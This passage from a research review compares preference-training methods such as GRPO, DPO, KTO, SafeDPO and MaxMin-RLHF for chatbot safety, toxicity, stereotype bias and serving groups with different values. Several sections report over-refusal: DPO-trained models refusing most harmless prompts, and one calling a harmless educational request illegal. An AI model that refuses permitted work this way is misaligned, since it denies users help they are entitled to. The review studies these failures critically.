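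Some evidence suggests that the signal from GRPO was weak rather than absent. GRPO improved both toxicity and emotional awareness, and both effects were just significant (p-values of 0.045 and 0.034). The gain in emotional awareness was about three answers in a hundred, which is a lot for random inconsistencies to produce between otherwise identical models. But p-values this close to the threshold are weak evidence in this study. Comparing the weights of a GRPO model with those of the original would show whether training had changed anything.

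Whichever explanation is right, the experiment shows little about how GRPO performs when it works. It shows at most that this setup barely trained the models.

### When every answer in a group is unsafe

Even with a good scorer, GRPO can lack useful comparisons. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, studied this problem in models that write out their reasoning before answering. In a preliminary test with harmful prompts and a reward of either safe or unsafe, all eight answers were unsafe in about half of the groups. The answers in each of those groups received the same reward, so they gave GRPO no training signal.

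If the model has a probability s of answering a prompt safely, and a group has G answers, the probability that the group contains both safe and unsafe answers is

1 − s^G − (1 − s)^G

The table gives this probability for several values.

| Chance that one answer is safe | Group of 4 | Group of 8 | Group of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 97% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 81% |
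| 1% | 4% | 8% | 28% |

The figures are the same if "safe" and "unsafe" are swapped. The lack of signal does no harm when a model almost always answers safely, but when it almost always answers unsafely, GRPO gets the least signal from the prompts that most need work. Larger groups help but take more compute to generate. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also traces the problem to identical rewards within a group, and proposes changing the reward statistics that determine the advantages.

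The formula assumes a yes-or-no reward. A scorer that gives finer scores will rarely give two answers exactly the same score, but dividing by the standard deviation can then exaggerate tiny differences. If four insults score 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11, the last one gets an advantage of +1.73, and the model learns from a difference that may be only an error in the scorer.

Chen and colleagues also found that unsafe answers became more varied during training. Their version of GRPO includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers. When all the advantages are zero, only this bonus and the penalty for drift affect training. If the two have equal weight, each unsafe answer's probability becomes proportional to the square root of its original probability. Two insults with probabilities of 90% and 10% would move to 75% and 25%, and the model would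 be no safer. The formula in Ali and colleagues' supplement has no entropy bonus, so their models shouldn't have had this problem.

The remedy, called Beacon, adds four things to GRPO:

- It pairs the best answer in each group with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on, then trains only on the 75% of pairs with the largest gaps.
- For harmful prompts, it also trains the model to imitate a safe answer prepared in advance. This gives the model something to learn even if all its own answers are unsafe.
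- It rewards answers to harmful prompts for safety alone, but answers to harmless prompts must also be useful and honest. This discourages the model from refusing everything.
- It adds an extra penalty for drift on harmless prompts only.

The table shows the average safety error, which combines the rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks with the refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts. ThinkSafe trains a model only to imitate safe answers, and Beacon took its safe answers from the same data.

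| Model | Untrained | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 24.9% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% | 15.5% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 6.3% |

The abstract reports a reduction of up to 32.83 percentage points, which compares Beacon with the untrained 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Compared with GRPO on the same model, the reduction was about 10 points.

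For the two Qwen models, most of the improvement over GRPO may come from the safe example answers, since imitating them alone brought the error down to about 5%. For the DeepSeek models, imitation did worse than GRPO, and combining the two did much better than either. Three earlier methods for handling equal rewards, none of which uses safe examples, did no better than ordinary GRPO on Qwen3-8B, with errors between 16.1% and 16.5%.

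Chen and colleagues tried to measure each part's contribution by removing parts in turn, but one of their figures can't be right as described. With only pair filtering and the safe examples, they report an average safety error of 2.36% and a refusal rate of 14.4% on harmless prompts. The refusal rate is one of the four numbers averaged, so the average would have to be at least 3.6%. The comparison between whole methods is more reliable. Human evaluators put the error on Qwen3-8B at 1.9% for Beacon and 16.8% for GRPO, close to the automatic scores.

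Ordinary GRPO cut the safety error by 19 and 23 points in the DeepSeek models, but it barely helped or did harm in the Qwen models. These runs used LoRA, as did the experiment by Ali and colleagues, so LoRA alone doesn't prevent GRPO from changing a model. The reward came from an existing reward model that scored every new answer. On Qwen3-8B, the only model for which the paper reports DPO, GRPO had the lower error, at 15.5% against 17.9%. A gap of 2.4 points on one model doesn't show that GRPO is better, but it suggests that DPO's large advantage in Ali and colleagues' experiment came from something in the setup.

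Similar answers could explain part of GRPO's weak result in the four-part study. Uncensored models probably answer some provocative questions about women with an insult nearly every time. But in the test by Chen and colleagues, half of the groups contained only unsafe answers, and the model could still learn from the rest. The answers would have to be alike on nearly every prompt to leave seven different models almost unchanged.

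### What a fair comparison needs

GRPO needs a reward model trained on the same human ratings that DPO uses, as in the standard RLHF procedure that Zeng and colleagues describe. To handle several dimensions, *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) trains one reward model to predict separate scores for qualities such as safety and helpfulness, and combines these scores into a single reward for GRPO.

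A reward model trained on the ratings from Ali and colleagues would read a prompt and an answer and predict how people would rate the answer's toxicity and emotional awareness. The team could train it on most of the prompts and test it on the rest. It might not be very accurate, because there are only 5,475 ratings per dimension, raters often disagreed, and one model wrote all the answers. Before using the reward model on the other six models, the team should ask people to rate a few hundred of those models' answers and check its predictions against those ratings.

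Using GPT-4o-mini as the scorer would be easier but would make the comparison with DPO less fair. GRPO would train on GPT-4o-mini's judgments while DPO trained on people's, and GPT-4o-mini also grades the final test.

A reward model alone wouldn't make the comparison clean, because the algorithms would still differ in both the answers and the judgments they learn from. Training four versions of each model would separate these differences:

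- DPO on the existing pairs, as in the study.
- DPO on pairs of newly written answers, with the reward model choosing the winner.
- GRPO on newly written answers, with the reward model's scores.
- GRPO with the same scores shuffled at random within each group.

If both DPO versions did equally well, it would not matter much whether the answers were new. A gap between DPO and GRPO on new answers would come from the algorithms. If GRPO did no better with real scores than with shuffled ones, it would not be learning from the ratings.

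The same β doesn't restrain the two algorithms equally, so the team should try several values for each and compare models that have drifted equally far from the reference model. They should also report the share of groups in which the rewards differed. If that share is close to zero, GRPO has had almost nothing to learn from, and a low score isn't evidence of how well the algorithm works.

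## What other studies show about training methods, toxicity and bias

Ali and colleagues found that DPO reduced toxicity far more than GRPO, but GRPO may have had no useful rewards to learn from. Other studies rank the algorithms differently. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in training examples, rewards and starting models, although the algorithm can matter even when these are the same.

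Most of these studies measure harmful answers, which only partly overlap with toxic ones. For example, polite instructions for making a bomb are harmful but not toxic. Several studies also count how often a model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer.

### Refusals in Singlish

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tried to make a chatbot safer in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. They started with SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 for Southeast Asian languages, and built prompts from posts on Singaporean forums. The training data contained SEA-Lion's original reply to each prompt and, for harmful prompts only, a refusal written by GPT-4o.

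The team compared SFT, DPO and Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad. KTO starts with r = log[p(y)/q(y)], which measures how much more probable an answer has become than it was in the reference model. It compares r with a baseline z, the model's average drift from the reference model, and tries to increase

σ(β(r − z)) for a good answer, or σ(β(z − r)) for a bad one.

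DPO could use only the harmful prompts, because the harmless ones had no second reply to form a pair, while KTO could use all of them. KTO would also suit the ratings that Ali and colleagues collected, since their participants judged one answer at a time, but someone would have to decide which ratings count as good.

| Training | Toxic replies to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
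|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on harmful prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

DPO made the model refuse more than two thirds of harmless prompts. Comparing the last two rows suggests that the training data, rather than the algorithm, was responsible. Without the harmless prompts, KTO also made the model refuse far too much, slightly more than DPO did after SFT. Every DPO pair favored refusal, and none showed the model when to answer. A fairer test of DPO would add pairs in which a helpful reply to a harmless prompt is preferred to a refusal.

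The differences in toxicity among the trained models mean little. After SFT and KTO, 99.6% of replies to harmful prompts were refusals and 8.7% were toxic, so at least 8.3% were both. The toxicity classifier may have flagged offensive words that the refusals repeated. The abstract's claim of a 99% reduction in toxicity doesn't match the table, where toxicity fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. The 99% seems to describe refusals, which rose from 9.3% to 99.6%, or 99.5% of the possible increase.

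Lim and colleagues found that preference training after SFT reduced toxicity more than SFT alone on ToxiGen, a test with statements about minority groups. SFT alone cut toxic replies from 19.5% to 9.8%, and following it with either DPO or KTO cut them to below 6%.

### Why the first words of an answer matter

The same algorithm and data can produce very different results in two models. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. They took pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with safety labels, and always treated the safer answer as the preferred one. On 500 harmful requests from the AdvBench test, the Mistral model answered safely 45.2% of the time and the Llama model 78.3%.

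The team then made one change, POET (Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training), which cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one. The safety rates rose to 82.1% and 87.3%, and the gap between the models shrank from 33 percentage points to 5.

Shortening the answers can help because DPO gives every word equal weight. Suppose the safe answer is a 10-word refusal and the harmful answer has 200 words. If training lowers the log-probability of each of the last 190 words by 0.1, the log-probability gap between the answers grows by 19. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.14. But the model is still as likely to begin the harmful answer, and once it has written "Sure, here's how", the rest will probably follow. POET keeps only the first 10 words of the harmful answer, so training has to change how the answers begin.

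Xiao and colleagues tested whether the beginning of an answer matters by cutting good and bad answers short at different points and having models finish them. The difference in quality appeared early, and each further word added less to it. The test used general instructions, but the early words probably matter even more for safety, because models often refuse or comply in the first sentence.

POET also removes differences in length, which may matter more than its focus on early words. On a general instruction-following test, the Mistral model's win rate, corrected for answer length, was 12.9% with DPO and 24.7% with POET. SamPO, which counts a random subset of words to reduce the effect of length, reached 22.4%. D²PO, which gives early words more weight, reached only 15.1%. The safety experiment didn't include SamPO or D²PO. It also didn't test whether the models refused harmless requests,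 so some of the gain in safety may have come from refusing more often in general.

### Over-refusal and weaker answers after DPO

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, describe three problems with using DPO for safety: refusals of harmless requests, worse answers in general, and the likelihood displacement described earlier, which they observed while training a Gemma model.

They tested eight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They first used SFT to teach each one to follow instructions, then trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF with one of four methods. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) is a variant of DPO that sets a fixed target for the gap between two answers, so training doesn't keep widening it. SafeDPO adds separate safety labels, and Suan is the paper's own method. The table shows averages calculated from the eight models' individual results.

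| Training | Harmful requests that succeeded (AdvBench) | Refusals of harmless requests (OR-Bench) | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 42.6% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 5.6% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| IPO | 22.6% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| SafeDPO | 1.7% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| Suan | 11.2% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

One of the harmless requests asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes. The DPO model replied that this was against the law, while the Suan model explained how to plan, isolate and test one.

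Suan differs from DPO in how it weights each pair. With DPO, every pair starts with the same weight. Suan's weight depends on which answer the model currently finds more probable:

weight = σ( log[p(B)/p(A)] − τ )

Here A is the better answer, and Cherednichenko and Klypa set τ to 1. In the Australian example, the untrained model is 55 times as likely to write the insult B as the polite answer A, which gives a weight of 0.95. If A were already 55 times as likely as B, the weight would be 0.007. Suan therefore gives little weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. It also penalises changes in the probability of either answer, which limits likelihood displacement.

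Because longer answers have lower probabilities, a short refusal can look much more probable than a long harmful answer even if the model would usually comply. Suan would give such a pair almost no weight. That could partly explain why Suan causes fewer needless refusals than DPO but also blocks fewer harmful requests.

These results are good evidence that the algorithm can matter, but they probably overstate Suan's advantage. The team chose Suan's settings using some of the same tests from the comparison, and ran the other methods with their published defaults. All the methods used the same learning rate, and a lower one might have made DPO refuse less. When the team varied β in a Llama model, Suan consistently did better than DPO on helpfulness and needless refusals, so the choice of β alone doesn't explain the difference.

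Models trained with the same algorithm can differ widely in how often they give unsafe answers. The POET and Suan studies both used DPO with PKU-SafeRLHF data and tested on AdvBench, but the rate of unsafe answers was 55% for Mistral-7B in the POET study and 3% for Llama 3.1 in the Suan study. The studies used different models, different training settings and possibly different standards for judging answers.

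### Separate labels for safety

Preference data can also train a model to give harmful answers. If someone asks how to pick a neighbour's lock, the most helpful answer may be the most harmful one. Raters who judge only helpfulness will then prefer it, and DPO will make it more probable. PKU-SafeRLHF avoids this by separately recording which answer is more helpful and whether each answer is safe.

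SafeDPO uses the safety labels in three ways:

- If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps the winner and loser.
- If both answers are unsafe, it drops the pair.
- If a safe answer beats an unsafe one, it requires a larger gap than ordinary DPO does.

*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three rules follow from subtracting a penalty C from the reward of every unsafe answer. Suppose raters who judge helpfulness prefer an unsafe answer to a safe one by three to one. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the unsafe answer's reward is then higher by log 3, or about 1.1. With C = 2, the safe answer's reward is higher by 0.9, which gives it a 71% chance of being preferred. A large enough penalty reverses any such preference, as the swap does, and makes both answers in an unsafe pair so improbable that their order hardly matters.

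These rules would address two problems described earlier in the study by Ali and colleagues. SafeDPO would drop pairs in which both answers are insults instead of rewarding the milder one, and it would prefer the non-toxic answer when the toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings conflict. The team could try SafeDPO without collecting new ratings, because participants had judged the toxicity of each answer separately.

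The evidence on how well SafeDPO works is mixed. In the Suan experiments it blocked almost every harmful request, but helpfulness fell so far that Cherednichenko and Klypa consider some of its safety scores meaningless, since a model that writes nonsense also gives no harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues found a milder trade-off in two smaller models, where SafeDPO was safer than SFT but somewhat less helpful.

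Their own method, BSO (Bregman Safety Optimization), keeps SafeDPO's swapping and dropping but gives more weight to pairs in which the model still favours an unsafe answer over a safe one. BSO scored higher than SafeDPO on safety and helpfulness in both models. But the extra weight had to be small, because raising it too far made both scores collapse in the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The comparison didn't include ordinary DPO, so it doesn't show how much the separate labels contributed.

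### GRPO and self-written refusals

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) also studied reasoning models, which may recognise a harmful request and comply anyway. ThinkSafe adds a sentence before each harmful prompt stating that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse. The model writes its reasoning and refusal, and a separate safety model removes any unsafe answers. Training then teaches the original model to give the remaining answers without the extra sentence. The training data also include the model's ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

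The team compared this with GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B. GRPO used one reward for safety and another for correct formatting. Neither reward penalised refusing a harmless request.

| Training | Average safety error | Average reasoning score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 hours |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | about 3 hours |

The safety error is again the average of three harmful-answer rates and one rate of needless refusals. ThinkSafe refused 6.4% of harmless prompts, slightly more than the untrained model's 5.2%, so its improvement came from fewer harmful answers. GRPO's average error was 37.0%. If its harmful-answer rates had been the same as ThinkSafe's, it would have had to refuse about 36% of harmless prompts to reach that average. ThinkSafe therefore gave fewer harmful answers than GRPO, refused fewer harmless prompts, or both.

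Averaging the two kinds of error can make a nearly useless model look like an improvement. Another method in the paper, DirectRefusal, trains a model to refuse without reasoning about the request. It lowered the average error from 48.2% to 43.9%, but the model refused 83.6% of harmless prompts.

ThinkSafe's advantage depends on what the model can already do. It cut the average safety error from 22.6% to 5.1% in Qwen3-4B, but only from 50.2% to 42.2% in the smallest DeepSeek model. Lee and colleagues warn that the method relies on the model having some safety knowledge from earlier training. That would fit Chen and colleagues' results, in which ThinkSafe beat GRPO on Qwen models but not on DeepSeek models.

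The added sentence was also essential. Training Qwen3-8B on answers it had written without that sentence slightly increased the error, from 19.6% to 21.3%. The filter had kept a prompt only if five answers in a row were safe, so most of the data came from prompts that the model already handled well.

### How BBQ measures stereotypes

None of these results show whether a model has become less biased, because a polite answer can still contain a stereotype.

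The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests for stereotypes with 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine characteristics, including gender, age, religion and physical appearance. In one question, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher. The model has to say who is a good preschool teacher, and its options are the man, the woman and "not answerable".

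In the ambiguous version, the story contains no other information, so the right answer is "not answerable". A model that picks the woman may be relying on a stereotype. In the clear version, the man has more experience and the woman has many bad reviews, so the right answer is the man. A model that still answers "not answerable" is not using this evidence.

Both the ambiguous and the clear versions are necessary, because a model that always says it can't tell would get every ambiguous question right and every clear one wrong. Similarly, a chatbot can look safe because it refuses everything.

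### DPO on gender and its side effects

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, used DPO to reduce gender bias in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They turned 3,847 gender questions from BBQ into 7,694 pairs, each with the right answer preferred to one of the two wrong ones. They tested the models on 961 other gender questions and on all the questions about the other characteristics.

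Overall accuracy improved for most characteristics, including ones that weren't in the training data, but accuracy on ambiguous questions fell for some of them. The decline for physical appearance was significant in all three models (p < 0.001), and accuracy also fell for sexual orientation and disability. Training a model not to guess based on gender had made it guess more based on other characteristics, such as weight.

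One possible reason is that half of the gender questions were clear, so "not answerable" was the wrong answer to them. Training may have made the models generally more willing to name a person, which would help on clear questions and hurt on ambiguous ones. Training another version only on ambiguous questions would test this. Paraschou and colleagues also cite a study of Llama 3 70B's internal representations. When a question about race was ambiguous, the safety-trained model often failed to represent race in its early layers, which probably kept its safeguards from activating.

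The study has two limitations. The training and test questions on gender came from the same benchmark, and the team describes balancing them by type of question but not by story. Different versions of the preschool story could appear in both sets, which would make the improvement on gender look larger than it is. The main measure, accuracy, also doesn't distinguish a stereotyped guess from the opposite guess, so a fall in accuracy on ambiguous questions shows that a model is guessing more, but not necessarily that its guesses are more prejudiced.

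### DPO, PPO and GRPO on bias

Earlier work on bias used either DPO with carefully chosen pairs or PPO with a reward model. *C2PO* (2025) notes that these methods often need expensive labels for social groups or hand-picked data. It also lists a 2024 method called GRPO, which tries to improve results for whichever group is worst off and is unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization, which has the same acronym.

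In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) compared DPO, PPO and standard GRPO, using IPO as their version of DPO. They trained Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters and no earlier preference training, on 20,999 prompts. With IPO, the model learned from a good and a bad answer to each prompt. With PPO and GRPO, it wrote new answers, which a reward model scored for bias.

To build the reward model, the team had three language models pick the most and least biased sentences in sets of four. The team converted these choices into scores between 0 and 1 and trained a small model to predict them. GRPO then used this model to score each new answer.

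GRPO did best on all three tests of bias and toxicity: ambiguous BBQ questions, text about different social groups, and prompts that tend to provoke toxic replies. IPO and PPO also improved on the untrained model. GRPO also raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so the gains didn't come from a general loss of knowledge.

The comparison with PPO is fairly convincing because both algorithms used the same prompts and reward model. Reddy and colleagues attribute GRPO's advantage to steadier training. They report that the second network PPO uses to predict rewards barely improved, and that rewards varied less than half as much under GRPO, with an average standard deviation of 0.067 compared with 0.143. The difference in variation is weaker evidence of steadier training if the GRPO figure measures variation within groups, since four answers to one prompt will usually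 get more similar rewards than answers to different prompts.

The comparison with IPO is harder to interpret because the source of feedback changed along with the algorithm. The reward model was also trained partly on BBQ sentences, which may have helped PPO and GRPO on that test. Training with IPO on pairs of new answers ranked by the same reward model would make the comparison fairer.

The BBQ test also used only ambiguous questions and left out the clear ones. All the models had trained on 999 prompts from another dataset in which the answer can never be determined, so they may have learned to say "can't tell" whenever a question mentions two people. That habit would improve their results on the ambiguous questions, and TruthfulQA wouldn't detect it.

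It is also unclear how well the reward model recognises polite stereotypes. The team checked it against an automatic score for attacks on people's identity and found a rank correlation of 0.47, higher than for five other bias and toxicity models. But calling all women caring and nurturing isn't an attack, so this check provides little evidence of whether the reward model would penalise it.

Few recent experiments measure stereotypes before and after preference training, and these two tested different things. Neither compared more than one algorithm on both kinds of BBQ question. There is more evidence on toxicity, but it can't substitute for the missing tests of stereotypes.

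### Where each method has done better

SFT has worked well when developers had good safe answers for the model to imitate. GPT-4o wrote these answers in the Singlish study. The models trained in ThinkSafe wrote their own, which is cheaper but only works if the model can already refuse harmful prompts. Both datasets also included ordinary answers to harmless prompts, and neither caused many needless refusals.

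DPO has been effective at suppressing harmful answers when the training pairs rank safe answers above unsafe ones, but it has often made models refuse harmless requests too. On the same data, Suan and IPO caused far fewer needless refusals but let more harmful requests through. Developers who use DPO have reason to include pairs that reward helpful answers and to check whether differences in answer length are distorting the training.

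KTO is most useful when people have rated answers individually, or when harmless prompts have only one answer each. Its advantage over DPO in Singlish disappeared when it was trained without the harmless prompts.

GRPO has done better when a reward model could score new answers and the starting model produced a useful mix of good and bad ones. It beat imitation training on two DeepSeek models and beat PPO on bias in Phi-2. If the reward covers only safety, however, GRPO does little to keep the model answering harmless questions.

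## What the findings mean for models that serve people with different values

A developer who has collected ratings from many kinds of people still has to decide what the model should do with their differences. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three things a pluralistic model might do:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Developers may also exclude some answers for safety.
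- A steerable model answers faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as a culture, a political school or a particular value.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population does. If 60% of Germans favour a policy, a model that represents Germans should favour it in 60% of its replies.

Showing several views suits advice, but the model may give a weak position the same standing as a strong one. Steering a model toward a group's views suits writing assistance, but the model may stereotype that group. Matching a population's opinions suits simulated surveys, but the model will repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

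### One model trained on everyone's ratings

Pooled ratings train a model to present several views only if raters prefer answers that do so. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some researchers consider ordinary preference training compatible with Overton pluralism, because long chatbot replies usually include a few perspectives. In the study by Ali and colleagues, however, none of the instructions for writing the answers asked for several views, so the preference pairs can rarely have rewarded answers for including them.

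A model trained on pooled ratings is also hard to steer. It receives only the prompt, so it can't answer a conservative and a liberal differently unless they say who they are, and its training includes no examples of adjusting answers when they do. Training a separate model on each group's ratings would be a crude way to steer, but the models Ali and colleagues trained this way differed little, and nobody asked the groups whether they recognised their own views in the answers.

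The pooled model fails most clearly at matching a population. Even when every vote stays in the data, DPO usually doesn't reproduce the raters' split, because the result also depends on β and the reference model. If it did, the model would match the answers people like to receive rather than the ones they would give. For example, someone might want a chatbot to reply politely to a question that they would answer rudely themselves. At temperature 0, which Ali and colleagues used in their tests, a model gives the same answer every time, so it can't match a divided population.

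Preference training may even make the match worse. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that models without this training partly match the opinions in their pre-training data. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that standard alignment methods reduce this kind of pluralism.

### An overall match that fails both groups

A model can match a population as a whole while misrepresenting everyone in it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an invented example with two equal-sized groups and a question with two possible answers. The first two rows of the table come from the survey, and the third adds a model that treats everyone alike.

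| Share choosing answer A | Group 1 | Group 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model that reverses the groups | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Model that ignores groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With two possible answers, the total variation distance between a model and a population is the difference between the shares of their responses that give a particular answer. Overall, this distance is zero for both models. Within each group, it is 0.6 for the model that reverses the groups and 0.3 for the one that ignores them. A developer who asked the reversing model to speak for group 1 would get group 2's opinions and could not detect the error from the overall distance. Wu and Bodhwani present the reversal as a mathematical possibility, not something they observed in a real model.

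Checking each group separately requires enough people in each one. The sample of Ali and colleagues would include about nine Black women over 50 if age, gender and ethnicity were independent, which is too few to estimate that group's views. Researchers have also studied the three kinds of pluralism unevenly. Only four of the 29 studies that met the survey's criteria tested whether a model covers the range of views, and all four tested this for a population as a whole, not for separate countries or subgroups.

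### Averages and the worst-off group

When one answer has to serve everyone, the developer needs a rule for weighing the groups' preferences against each other. Suppose the table shows how much each group values each of two answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Answer B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

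The average for A is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78, so maximising the average leads to A. Maximising the value to the worst-off group leads to B instead.

If a model switches from A to B, each member of the majority loses 0.30 and each member of the minority gains 0.25. Under the average rule, A wins as long as the group that prefers it makes up more than about 45% of the population. Under the worst-off rule, B wins whatever the groups' sizes, even if the minority is only 1% of the population and each person in the other 99% loses more than each minority member gains. A developer who finds both rules too extreme could use a weighted combination of the worst-off group's value and the average. In this example, B wins once the worst-off group's value has more than about 43% of the weight.

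Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned the worst-off rule into a training method. They show that a single reward model learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by size. They also derive a minimum for how badly the resulting language model must serve a group, which rises as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive. Their method works in four steps:

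1. Start with several reward models, one for each supposed group.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Refit each reward model to its own raters, and repeat the assignment until it settles.
4. Train the language model with PPO. At each step, find the group with the lowest reward and update the model in that group's favour.

The groups come from people's choices, so they don't have to be demographic. This is an advantage, given how poorly demographics predict individual ratings.

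In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This was an easy case because the two preferences are compatible, unlike those in the table.

The team then used a model with 7 billion parameters and had GPT-4 play raters with different tastes. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% of that group's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. Language models trained on such uneven data lost to the untrained model in about 55% of comparisons judged by the minority's tastes. MaxMin-RLHF won between 54% and 60% of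 comparisons for every group.

That contrast probably overstates the benefit, because MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from equal groups. It beat a single reward model that also had equal groups by an average of about 3 percentage points, on only 50 test prompts. The simulated raters were also easy to sort, and the method grouped all of them correctly after four rounds. Real people who gave five ratings each, as in the study by Ali and colleagues, would be much harder to sort.

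A deeper problem with the worst-off rule is that it requires the groups' rewards to be on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 0.4 to all the minority's rewards would change none of its predicted choices. But the minority's rewards would then be 0.70 for answer A and 0.95 for B. The worst-off group would get 0.70 from A and 0.60 from B, so the rule would pick A instead of B. Comparisons between answers can't show which set of rewards is right. Ratings of single answers can help because they record how good or bad each person finds an answer, although groups may use the rating scale differently.

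*MPO* (2025) adds two practical drawbacks of MaxMin-RLHF. Balancing competing objectives can make training unstable, and training several reward models is expensive.

### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply a similar idea to DPO. Their method is the other GRPO mentioned earlier, not Group Relative Policy Optimization. It minimises

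the largest of L₁, L₂, …, L_K

where each L is the average DPO loss on one group's preference pairs. During training, each group has a weight. After each example, the program multiplies the weight of the group it came from by

exp(η × loss × N / n)

and rescales all the weights so that they add up to one. Here N is the total number of examples, n is the number from that group, and η sets how quickly the weights change. Groups with high losses gain weight and so have more influence on the model. The factor N/n makes up for small groups appearing less often.

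Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, this method puts the group's name in the prompt, so the model can answer different groups differently. In the example above, it could give A to the majority and B to the minority, so neither would have to compromise. This makes the model steerable, but it helps only if the prompt identifies the user's group.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a 2-billion-parameter model and IPO in place of DPO. In each pair, the better answer was the country's most common one and the worse answer was a random other option. Compared with ordinary IPO, the robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country, averaged over five runs. The two countries to which the method gave more weight had been the worst served from the start. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them,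 these were Egypt and Japan. In that case, a shortage of data wasn't the only reason the model served some countries poorly, because Japan had the most data of the five.

A high loss can also mean that a group's members disagree with each other. A perfect model's loss is 0.33 if they split nine to one on every pair, and 0.64 if they split two to one. The method would keep giving weight to the divided group even after the model has learned all it can about that group's preferences. This could matter a good deal for toxicity, where members of the same demographic group often disagree. Using each country's most common answer avoided the problem in the experiment, but it also removed each country's minority answers from the data.

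Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has little advantage when the groups are balanced and equally hard to learn, and that focusing on the worst-served group can lower average performance. They offer a setting that trades average performance against performance for that group, but leave open how to choose its value.

### Rewarding a range of views

Developers can also train a model to present several views in one answer. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) did this with Group Relative Policy Optimization in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. Their data pair each social situation with at least five perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. The trained model lists perspectives on a situation and then summarises them.

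The largest part of the reward is for coverage, the share of the reference perspectives that the answer includes. A text-similarity model matches each perspective in the answer to at most one reference perspective, so repeating an idea doesn't count twice. The answer also earns smaller rewards for perspectives that differ from one another and for correct formatting. The reward depends on what each new answer contains, so GRPO has differences to learn from, which may not have been true in the experiment by Ali and colleagues.

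The table compares trained models with models that the team only prompted to give several perspectives. OP-Bench is a separate benchmark of social and political questions.

| Model | Match with reference perspectives (0–100) | OP-Bench (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
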